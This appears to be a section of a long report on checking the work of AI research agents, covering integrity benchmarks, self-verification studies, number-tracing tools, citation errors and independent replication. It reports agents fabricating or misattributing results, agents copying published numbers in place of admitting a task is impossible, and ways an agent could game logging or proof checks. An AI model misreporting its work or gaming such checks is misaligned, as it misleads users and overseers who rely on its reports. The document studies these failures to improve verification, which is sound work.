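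Such contradictions often arise when nobody updates the text after the results change, and not only in agents' papers. One passage in *Into the Unknown* names GPT-5.6-Sol as the only agent with papers that pass the integrity check, but the main results table shows three such agents. The researchers apparently wrote the passage before they added the last two agents.

More time does not seem to help agents notice when they misreport their work. Lee and colleagues compared each agent's longer runs with its shorter ones and found no meaningful link between running time and the share of integrity items passed. Longer runs may have involved harder problems, which could hide a benefit from the extra time.

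### Measuring self-checks against an answer key

Agents' checks in the 64 logs are often weak, but we can't tell from the logs how often a check gives the wrong verdict, because the open problems have no known answers. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens on tasks with known answers. The study covers ten terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's command line. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times.

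For each attempt, the researchers found the point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on the result. The test showed whether the solution was correct at that point, which the agent did not know, and the researchers could compare this with the result of the agent's own check.

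The agents tried to check their solution in 99.5% of cases, even though their basic instructions did not ask for it. But the checks missed 38.6% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they detected. When a check signaled an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.

In a rough tally for 100 tasks, based on averages across the ten agents, about 32 of the first complete solutions are right and 68 are wrong. The agent detects about 42 of the wrong ones and repairs 21 of those. It finds no problem with the other 26 wrong solutions or with about 29 of the right ones, so a solution that passes the agent's check is right only about half the time.

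| | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solutions that passed the agent's check and were right | Tasks right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.8% | 23.7% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Average of ten agents | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% | 57.3% |

GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, but repaired three times as large a share of those it detected. Perhaps the stronger agent makes fewer blatant mistakes, so the rest are harder to see. If so, better agents will make fewer errors without getting better at spotting the ones that remain.

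These figures describe the first round of checks on the first complete solution. Agents often improved their work afterwards, raising the average share of tasks they got right from 31.9% at that point to 57.3% at the end. The study used language models to identify when a solution was complete and what the check had shown. When tested on 20 runs that people had labelled, those models got all the labels right between 77% and 87% of the time, so differences of a few points between agents mean little.

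An analysis is also harder to check than a terminal task, because a wrong denominator triggers no error message. The rate of missed errors in research could therefore be higher than 38.6%, though nobody has measured it the same way.

### Two papers without misreporting

The most favourable evidence comes from a "shadow evaluation" reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. For each of two unpublished machine learning papers, the researchers gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for using the model. The original papers' authors then graded and rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

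The reasons for rejection included poorly chosen data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence, but not false reporting. The researchers reviewed the agents' code and logs and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion more compelling. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative.

The main agent in each run could delegate work to subagents, and the researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before the final draft. Five cases are too few to estimate a catch rate, and the count excludes any that both the agent and the researchers missed.

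The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Part of the difference comes from how each evaluation defined misreporting. The shadow evaluation looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive, while a paper could also fail the integrity rubric for a careless mismatch that benefited nobody. The instruction to double-check subagents may have helped too. The result on two papers could also be luck, but that is hard to believe because the model failed about a third of its integrity items elsewhere.

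The agents in the shadow evaluation also noticed many weaknesses in their own papers. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF and never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised several objections that the human experts later made, for example that one agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but did not fix the experiments. A reader who finds a long list of limitations in an agent's report should check whether any of them undermines the main result, since the agent may have known about the problem and carried on.

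### How far the figures apply to ordinary use

*MLR-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark cited by Lee and colleagues, drew 201 research topics from machine learning workshops and found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. That is close to the 84% of papers that failed the integrity check in 2026, but the tasks and standards were different, so the similar rates don't show that agents have failed to improve. The 2026 failure rate also varied by agent, from 27% for GPT-6-Astra to 100% for six other agents.

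Ordinary analyses should contain fewer misstatements than the benchmark papers, partly because most people ask agents for something much smaller than a new result in plasma physics. A hospital that wants a readmission rate needs one table join and one division, which leaves fewer places where the report might not match the code. The person asking may also look at the output halfway through and object.

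Other differences point the opposite way. The benchmark agents ran at their highest reasoning settings with ample computing power, and their written instructions required every number to trace to a log. A user who types a one-line request into a cheaper model provides none of that. The benchmark also required agents to hand over their code and logs, which an ordinary user may never see.

The 135 papers are also a narrow sample, because all nine agents worked on the same 15 problems, mostly in the physical sciences and computing. A badly worded problem could therefore mislead all nine. None of the problems resembles a survey analysis or a market forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both released newer models since the test.

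A count of failed items does not show how often the main conclusion would change, which is the biggest gap for someone deciding whether to rely on a report. The integrity check fails a paper for a wrong baseline figure, which could reverse its finding, and also for an outdated sentence in the limitations section, which might affect nothing.

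## Can each number and claim be traced to its source?

Tracing a number means finding the recorded result it came from, then confirming that the result belongs to the experiment, metric and run that the sentence describes. The second step matters because a real result can be attached to the wrong claim. *Beyond fabrication*, a study of papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, found that about four in five unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's own files but belonged to something else.

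Older checks on reported numbers need only the paper. Statcheck, a program for psychology papers, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom reported with it. If a paper gives a t-statistic of 2.10 with 48 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.001, statcheck flags it, because the p-value should be about 0.04. GRIM tests whether a reported mean of whole-number answers is possible given the number of answers. With 25 answers, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.47 is impossible.

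When researchers ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values, about half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. But checks like statcheck test only whether a paper's numbers are consistent with each other, so a mean copied from the wrong experiment can still pass.

### How to trace a number

*Beyond fabrication* presents a program that does the tracing without a language model. A person can follow the same steps by hand.

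The program first lists the numerical claims. It takes every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and saves the words around it. If the number is in a table, it saves the row label, column header and caption instead. It skips other whole numbers because most are counts or years, so it would miss an error such as a paper reporting ten random seeds when the agent ran nine.

Next, the program looks for candidates, meaning values in the result files that round to the reported number. It searches logs, data tables and similar output, but not the agent's notes or code, because a number the agent wrote there may not be a result. One paper reported that a quantity called half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The program found two candidates, and the better one was 0.87487, under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".

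It then uses the surrounding words to decide whether a candidate is the right one. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the candidate's label and file path, the score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Suppose the claim has eight words, the label has six, and they share four. Together they contain ten different words, so the score is 4/√80, or about 0.45. The entropy value scored 0.38, well above the pass mark of 0.12.

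A high score can still be a coincidence if the files contain hundreds of similar numbers with similar labels. To test for this, the program creates up to ten decoys by slightly changing the number's last digits, for example to 0.8747 and 0.8751, and scores them the same way. It certifies the claim only if the original number reaches the pass mark and scores higher than every decoy. A person should review all other claims.

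Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a component called an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the program did not certify the number. A human labeller also judged that it came from the wrong source.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

To test how well this works, the researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 traced to the right result, 47 came from the wrong source, and six had no source in the files. Misattributed numbers were thus 89% of the 53 unsupported ones, or 81% after adjusting for how the numbers were sampled. Some of the six without a source came from earlier publications, so a missing source does not always mean the number was invented.

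The labellers found a baseline's score credited to the new method, and one seed's result presented as the average of three. In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in papers by The AI Scientist v2. One paper gave a score of 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version that the system had tested in a side experiment.

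A simple search for the number accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two test samples. The table pools all 211 labelled claims and adds results for a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same text and candidate values as the human labellers.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
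| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |
| Tracing program | 49% | 13% |

The tracing program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable. However, the researchers estimated that it certifies only about 23% of the numerical claims in a paper, after correcting for the extra certified numbers they had deliberately labelled.

Of the 126 numbers that the program did not certify, 80 (63%) were traceable, so a number marked "not verified" is not necessarily false. Some of the traceable numbers were in sentences with several other numbers, which lowered the score, and others came from large grids of results with nearly identical labels.

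The language model made the opposite kind of error. It accepted almost every traceable number but also 19 unsupported ones, all misattributed. The two methods work better together. On the 129 claims that the researchers had not used for tuning, the methods agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those were traceable. The language model rejected 27, 24 of them unsupported, so a reviewer with limited time could start with its rejections.

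These are small samples from one benchmark, and the labellers were members of the research team. Two of them agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but only after one corrected four labels that broke the written rules.

### Does the result depend on the judge?

The researchers also ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, though it could process only four of them, and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's. The other seven agents scored between 8% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although it had passed about 90% of its integrity items. The benchmark's judge checked only two or three criteria about numbers in each paper, so Claude may have reported its headline numbers correctly and been careless with the rest.

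Another explanation is that some agents label their files in ways the program can't match. The researchers doubt this, because the program certified 50% of the numbers they had labelled traceable for GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% for all other agents. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each paper were certified, which would bring the two rates closer together whatever the agents did.

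GPT-6-Astra had judged the whole benchmark, including its own papers, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven of those.

Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then those of the open-weight models. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's lead is just the result of a model favouring its own company. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers that could be chance. Nobody settled which judge was right where they differed, so the benchmark's count of 114 failures in 135 papers should be read as one judge's count.

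### Tracing the method as well as the number

A description of a method should also be traceable to its source, the code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a system that lists each claim with its dataset, metric, settings and reported value, finds the code that should correspond to it, and compares the two. ReAgent then runs the experiment. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method.

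The researchers tried it on 188 repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system for improving machine learning models. Each repository should have contained a report, code and results, but 92 could not be audited. The dataset or trained model was unavailable for 79, the code was missing from ten, and the report was missing from three. The researchers treated these 92 as unverifiable, which is fairer than calling them wrong, but readers still cannot check almost half of the output.

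The researchers audited the other 96 by hand and found that 28 had code or settings that did not match the report. One report credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but the code used a different technique. Running the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of those also had a mismatch, which running the code alone would not have revealed. ReAgent found seven of the eight by reading the code.

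ReAgent found 23 of the 28 mismatched repositories but also flagged 16 sound ones, which gives a recall of 82% and a precision of 59%. At that precision, a flag from ReAgent is a reason to inspect the code. ReAgent got both the code comparison and the rerun right for 71% of the repositories, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, did so for 35% with the same underlying model.

ReAgent also distinguishes a wrong number from a failed run. One repository reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, probably saved by a failed download, so the full experiment could not run. ReAgent recorded the claim as blocked, whereas a cruder check would have marked it false.

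### What the agent has to hand over

The easiest time to collect the records is before the agent starts, because a reviewer may be unable to recover them afterwards.

| Record | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code, data and software versions | Run the analysis and compare the code with the described method |
| Random seeds | Tell a chance difference from a real one |
| Complete logs | See which runs took place, which failed, and what the agent did next |
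| A plan dated before the results | Find steps that the agent dropped or changed |
| A list of all attempts and the rule for choosing between them | See whether the reported result was the best of many |
| A ledger of numbers | Go straight from a sentence to the run, file and line behind it |

Ding and colleagues ask for logs that contain the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run, and they reject screenshots and selected transcripts. The date on the plan should come from a system that the agent cannot edit, since an agent can type any date into a file.

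*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, has a ledger in a separate file that maps each sentence or table cell with a numeric claim to a line in a frozen set of results. A program had confirmed that every entry matched, but independent human sign-off was still pending when the paper came out. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes an earlier system that used links instead. A reader could follow a number in the text to a table, then to the output file, and then to the lines of code that produced it.

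An agent can also build the ledger as it writes. Meng and colleagues at Google had their ScientistOne system link each sentence containing a number to a line in the experiment log. A program then compared each number with the logged value, and 627 of 639 claims passed. Inspection showed that only two to four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. However, the program allows a difference of up to 5%, so 0.88 would pass against a logged 0.91. It also compares only the values, so a link to the wrong experiment would pass if the number matched. A ledger should therefore name the run, metric and data split, and a reviewer should check those against the sentence.

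### Claims that rest on documents

Many claims in a report rest on a publication instead of a run. For these, a reviewer has to check whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. In a 2025 report for the Australian government, the consulting firm Deloitte cited some sources that did not exist and others that did not support its claims.

Deloitte's report reviewed the computer system used to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the report, later released its correspondence with Deloitte. This includes a journalist's enquiry from August 2025 about four of the cited works. Two were books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed did not exist, and a third was an article that nobody could find. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney, cited under the wrong title.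 According to the enquiry, Deloitte cited it to support principles for designing software, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

A library search would have exposed the first three. It might well have missed the problem with the Carney article. The author, journal, year and issue were all correct, so somebody had to read the article to find the problem.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. After finishing the review, the firm's staff had used generative AI tools to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. They checked the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Newsday (2025) reported that the document also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, and that the firm would refund part of its A$440,000 fee. The department had asked it to refund the last instalment,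 A$97,587. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

No research agent wrote this report, but the same errors could easily appear in one that an agent wrote. They came in during formatting, after the analysis was finished, so a reviewer needs to check the citations in the final text. A reviewer who checked only an earlier draft could have missed them.

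Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the work was an analysis of computer code. But if a claim can stay the same after its source is removed, that source did not support it, and the reader needs to know what does.

Invented references are becoming more common in ordinary research too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in about 1 of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in 1 of every 277 in early 2026. Among research agents, the rate depends heavily on where the references come from. Meng and colleagues checked the bibliographies of five systems, including their own. DeepScientist, which relied on the language model's memory, invented 42 of its 201 references (21%). ScientistOne and The AI Scientist v2, which took their references from a database, invented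 none.

Checking whether a real source supports the sentence is harder, particularly when the material passes through several agents. In a deep research system, one agent may search the web, another write notes, and a third, the orchestrator, assemble the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems by comparing sampled sentences with the material each agent had received. They checked whether the material supported the sentence, whether the material had its own citation, and whether the agent had carried that citation forward.

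Agents that summarised a single document had faults in 0.9% to 14.9% of their sentences, while the agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system that wrote notes from many sources had faults in 70.8%. Of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% first appeared at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation faults, such as a missing reference for a supported statement. These rates are approximate, because the language model that did the checking agreed with human labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Still, they are a reason to compare the final sentence with the original document, because the agent's notes may already be wrong.

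Even a well-supported sentence can mislead if the agent left out a source that contradicts it. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that agents record conflicting as well as supporting evidence, and that evaluators measure how much effort it takes to check a claim. Without a record of conflicting evidence, a reviewer has to search for the missing sources.

### When a traced number is still wrong

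Tracing shows where a number came from, but the analysis that produced it may be wrong. In the earlier hospital example, a faulty join turned a readmission rate of 13.0% into 15.5%. The log would contain 15.5%, its label would match the sentence, and the ledger would point to the correct line, so a tracing program could work correctly and still approve the wrong rate.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a gap between the claim in a paper and what the computer ran. A proof assistant can correctly accept a proof of a different theorem from the one in the text, and this is more likely if an AI keeps rewriting the theorem until the software accepts it. Similarly, an agent that has to produce a log entry for every number could satisfy the rule with a script that only prints the number into a log. The tracing program accepts any result file as evidence, so a reviewer also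 has to read the code that wrote the entry and check whether it computed the number.

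## What does repeating the analysis independently show?

Repeating an analysis can expose a number that is traceable but wrong. How much it exposes depends on what the second analyst starts with.

| | Starts from | Can expose | Usually repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original code and data | Missing files, code that no longer runs, printed numbers that the code does not produce | Every semantic error in the code |
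| Independent rebuild from the written methods | The methods text and the supplied data | Coding slips, code that departs from the described method | Wrong definitions in the text, errors already in the supplied data |
| Independent rebuild from raw sources | The question and the original records | Errors in collecting, defining and cleaning the data as well | Mistakes that both analysts would make |

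In the earlier hospital example, rerunning the faulty join would give a readmission rate of 15.5% instead of 13.0% every time, because the code and tables would be the same. A second analyst with the two original tables and a description of the method would write a new join, and might well notice that 1,000 patients had become 1,100 rows. But if the agent had handed over only the joined table, the second analyst could easily get 15.5% too. Starting from the hospital's own records would avoid that.

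### What a rerun misses

In a famous case from economics, a replication found problems that recalculating the original spreadsheet would have missed. As Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff linked public debt above 90% of GDP to sharply lower growth, and became central to debates about austerity. The replication, led by a graduate student, found that the headline result depended on a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of available data and an unusual way of weighting countries.

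Such errors are common even in work that passes a rerun. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) covers 110 articles that teams of researchers reanalysed, all from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% were computationally reproducible, but the teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. Some contained large numbers of duplicated observations or mislabelled the main treatment variable.

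Even if every study that failed the rerun also had a coding error, roughly one study in ten must have passed it despite an error in its code. The true share is probably higher, since only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it. The articles were also not a random sample, and journals with weaker rules may publish work that is harder to reproduce.

Agents have made reruns much faster. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, reran 384 papers from three leading political science journals with a workflow directed by Claude. Claude assigned tasks and interpreted error messages, while fixed programs did the calculations. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched to the printed number of decimal places. When a paper's materials were available, the whole process typically took under ten minutes.

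The workflow fully reproduced 237 papers, or 62%. Most of the failures came from unavailable materials rather than problems in the code, since 109 papers had no replication package (the bundle of data and code that authors post) and 24 relied on restricted data. Among the 251 papers with usable materials, the workflow fully reproduced 94.4%, including ten whose code it first had to repair.

Xu and Yang compared coefficients but not standard errors, so a regression that wrongly treated patients on the same ward as independent would pass their check. Comparing standard errors too would not have caught the error, because a rerun would reproduce the same wrong values.

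### Agents that give the expected answer

To test the agents themselves, Alizadeh and colleagues built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. For 211 of the tasks, people had already run the code three times with identical results, so a wrong answer meant the agent had made an error. The other ten were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to say so. They tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex, using models that both companies have since replaced.

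| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks on which the agent failed to get a result | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given only code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the published paper too | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper and a request to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

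Codex often failed for mundane reasons, such as a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code worked around these problems every time.

The last three rows matter more to anyone using an agent as a checker. Each agent tried the ten impossible tasks three times. When Claude Code had the published paper, it got 11 of its 30 attempts wrong. The researchers found that agents tended to return the number printed in the paper instead of reporting that they could not reproduce it. A reader would think the result had been reproduced when nobody had recomputed it.

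In the final test, the researchers also told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Codex got much worse. Claude Code did no worse than it had with the paper alone, so seeing the published results seems to have been enough to make that agent less reliable. Ten tasks are too few for precise rates, but a checker can avoid the problem with little effort by giving the agent the code and data, asking what the code produces, and withholding the reported numbers until afterwards.

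### Asking the authors

A failed rerun can be hard to interpret, but the original authors often know why it failed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that the conference STAI-X used on 36 accepted papers before publication. Each paper's authors first filled in a checklist for every figure and table, stating which command produced it, how long that took and how closely a new run should match. Agents then examined the code and ran what they could, with a limit of 30 minutes for each of the 133 figures and tables.

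The agents got no fresh output for 85 of the 133, often because the full experiment was too long to run, but judged that 68 of those needed nothing from the authors. Three of the 48 successful runs needed attention because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors, covering ten papers, and 14 of these requests concerned missing code.

All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every request, but this doesn't show that all 20 results reproduced. In six cases, the agent had confirmed only that the missing code had been added. In another, a reviewer withdrew the agent's complaint about a missing calculation after finding the calculation elsewhere in the files.

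An AI research agent can fill in the same checklist, but its answers need more checking than an author's. An author may remember why a script uses a saved file, while an agent that has finished its session may have only its notes, which could contain the same mistake as the report.

### Rebuilding from the written methods

An independent rebuild repeats an analysis without using the original code. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this for 48 social science papers that people had already reproduced with the original code. Each agent received the data, a description of the methods and blank copies of the results tables, but never saw the original code, the paper or the results.

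The researchers tried seven combinations of language model and agent software. Depending on the combination, 78% to 91% of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the originals. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. With the best combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in OpenCode, more than 80% of the rebuilt coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals.

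These rates exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best combination produced 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the total. A confidence interval is also a generous standard here because it allows for differences between samples. Both analyses used the same data, so the same method should give the same number. By a stricter measure, the best combinations reproduced just over a fifth of the tables with the average cell within 2% of the original.

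The researchers used another agent to trace the discrepancies. It most often attributed them to papers that described their methods incompletely or differently from the code. For example, one paper did not explain how its data recorded party affiliation. Claude Code assumed that the code 100 meant Democrats, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Mistakes by the agents were the second most common cause, and missing data also caused some discrepancies.

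A failed attempt to rebuild an analysis is often a sign that the methods section is too vague. This matters for an AI-made report because if a competent analyst can't work out from the text how to get a number, a reader can't know what that number measures.

Sometimes the repeated analysis is wrong, or the two results differ only in form. Many of the largest discrepancies that Kohler and colleagues found were probably differences of scale, such as a paper that reported dollars when its data were in cents. Dong and colleagues mention a similar case from a project to reproduce papers from ICML, a machine learning conference. The project's organisers said a paper's result was incorrect, then withdrew the claim when they found the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

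Human researchers don't always reproduce the original results either. Brodeur and colleagues describe 23 cases in which researchers rewrote an analysis in different statistical software. Three showed major differences from the original results and ten showed minor ones. These researchers could consult the original code, which made their task easier than the agents'.

Repeating an analysis is more convincing if the analyst can't see the published results. Kohler and colleagues hid the results partly because agents in their early trials had often copied them. By contrast, the prototype that Kubota and colleagues built writes code from the text of a paper, compares the output with the published table, and revises the code until a language model scores the match at 95 out of 100 or the attempts run out. This could help to find an undocumented step, such as a rule for missing values. But a match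 is weak evidence that the table is right, because the program kept changing its method until it got one.

### Rebuilding a vote-by-mail study from its sources

The most detailed comparison between an agent's analysis and the same analysis redone by a person concerns voting by mail. In January 2026, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had Claude Code reproduce a 2020 paper he had co-written and extend it to the elections from 2020 to 2024. Counties in California, Utah and Washington had adopted the policy of mailing every voter a ballot at different times, and the paper used those differences to estimate the policy's effects. It found that the policy raised turnout by about two percentage points and had little or no effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

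Graham Straus, a doctoral student at UCLA, then did the same extension by hand, collecting new data and writing new code. Afterwards he read Claude's code line by line. According to Hall's essay *The 100x Research Institution*, Straus had no earlier involvement in the project and used no AI. The results are in Straus and Hall (2026), *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*.

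Claude Code reproduced the original coefficients exactly. It also correctly identified the first election under the new system for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted it. The exception was Imperial County, which it recorded as adopting the system by 2024, although the county did not vote to do so until July 2025. For elections in both datasets, Claude's figures and Straus's were almost identical, with correlations above 0.999.

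The biggest fault was missing data. Claude left out the 2020 and 2024 races for governor in Utah and Washington and the 2024 Senate races in both states, although the original paper had used such races. Counting the observations would have revealed the gap. Claude's analysis of vote share had 2,376 and Straus's had 2,609. The six missing races account for 204 county results, and the 2021 vote on recalling California's governor, which Straus chose to include, adds 58. Straus left out 29 results from Utah's 2022 Senate race, where Claude had counted an independent candidate as a Democrat, which brings the difference to 233.

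Claude also changed the original paper's definition of turnout by using only votes in presidential elections, which left 2022 out of the turnout analysis.

None of this changed the main estimates much. In the table, 0.01 means one percentage point. The vote-share estimates come from a model that gives each county its own curved trend over time.

| Estimated effect | Original paper | Claude Code | Straus, same definition of adoption | Straus, adoption means every voter got a ballot |
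|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Turnout, basic model | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.022 |

The close match between the two middle columns suggests that Claude's data and code are sound, but both columns use the same questionable definition of universal voting by mail. The original paper treated a California county as having it once the county adopted the Voter's Choice Act, a state law that counties could opt into. This definition worked until 2018. In 2020, because of the pandemic, California had every county mail ballots to all voters, and it later made this permanent. From 2020 on, the analysis therefore labelled some counties as not having universal voting by mail even though all their voters were getting ballots in the mail.

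Straus reran the analysis with every California county counted from 2020, and the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share more than doubled, to 0.009. This is still under one percentage point, but the change of definition changed the estimate far more than all the races Claude missed did.

It also undermined the reason for adding the new elections. The method works by comparing counties that have universal voting by mail with counties that don't. Utah and Washington had already adopted it in every county by 2020, so once California did the same, no county was left for comparison. The new elections could therefore add observations but very little information about the policy's effect.

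Claude did not mention this problem. Hall told Grossmann (2026), in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?*, that only an exceptional research assistant would have pointed out the flaw in the instructions. That is probably fair to Claude, but another analyst who followed the same instructions would also have got roughly 0.004 and concluded that Claude was right. A repeat analysis should therefore start from the research question rather than from the instructions.

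Straus and Hall concluded that Claude had done "a remarkably good job" of extending the main results in less than an hour, and that its small mistakes were ones a person might make. But they considered the analyses that went beyond the original paper generally "not of very high quality". In one of these, Claude's paper said the sample contained only counties that eventually adopted the Act, but the code explicitly included the others. Claude also excluded the 2024 election from one test when the instructions suggested excluding 2020.

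Claude skipped one requested analysis, a comparison of the policy's effects before and after 2018. Straus ran it, and in the version with a straight-line trend for each county, the effect on turnout was 2.3 percentage points up to 2018 and about 0.1 points afterwards. One would expect a drop like that if the comparison counties had started mailing ballots too, so including the analysis might have alerted a reader to the problem with the definition.

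This is a single case, and an easy one for the agent, which had an existing design to follow and well-organised public data. Newer models have also replaced the one used. Given the contrast between the extension and the new analyses, reviewers should still expect more trouble where the agent had no earlier paper to copy.

### When two analysts make the same mistake

Straus had at first made the same mistake about Imperial County, because the state's website was confusing, and corrected it only after reading a press release. Without that press release, the two datasets would have agreed on all 30 counties and both would have been wrong about Imperial. Straus and Claude also took their 2022 Senate results from the same source, the MIT Election Lab, so comparing their analyses would not have revealed an error in those results.

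Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. Some had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer most versions gave. This approach depends on the versions failing independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

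Each version was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, far more than would be expected if they failed independently. Programmers who had never spoken to each other had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

A second analysis still helps when both analysts make some of the same mistakes, but much less than it seems to. For example, suppose two analysts each get 10% of their results wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, and at most one matching pair of results in 82 will be wrong. Now suppose that half of each analyst's mistakes come from confusing sources that mislead both in the same way. Both will then be wrong more than 5% of the time, and about one matching pair in 18 will be wrong.

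Clinical trials have long used a form of independent rebuild called double programming. One programmer produces the tables for a trial, a second writes separate code for the same tables without seeing the first programmer's code, and software compares the two outputs. This is good at catching slips such as a wrong filter or a bad join. It offers little protection against a mistake in the analysis plan, because both programmers follow the same plan. If the plan counts patients who dropped out as recovered, both programs will too, and the tables will match.

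Running the same agent twice is a weaker version of double programming. Two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way and overlook the same things. Giving them the same instructions makes this more likely. In one of the STAI-X papers, a table came from saved results, according to the checklist. When Dong and colleagues ran the agent three times with that checklist, it used the saved results every time and did not repeat the experiments. In one of the runs with a blank checklist, the agent traced the numbers further back and found that the code for generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

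Copies of a model don't always agree, though. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on 20 papers. The overall quality of the tables was fairly stable, but about half of the coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount between runs. A coefficient that changes like this probably depends on a choice that the methods text leaves open, so a reviewer can find those choices with little effort by repeating the run. Repeated runs don't show whether those choices are defensible. A coefficient that stays the same may be right, or the model may be making the same wrong assumption each time.

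A reviewer can learn more from a second analysis by varying what the two analysts would otherwise share. Using a different model may help, although models trained on largely the same text could still have many habits in common. It probably helps more to give the second analyst the original question instead of the first agent's plan, and to have it find the data separately. A person who knows the subject should decide the few definitions that matter most, such as what counts as adopting a policy, before seeing either result.

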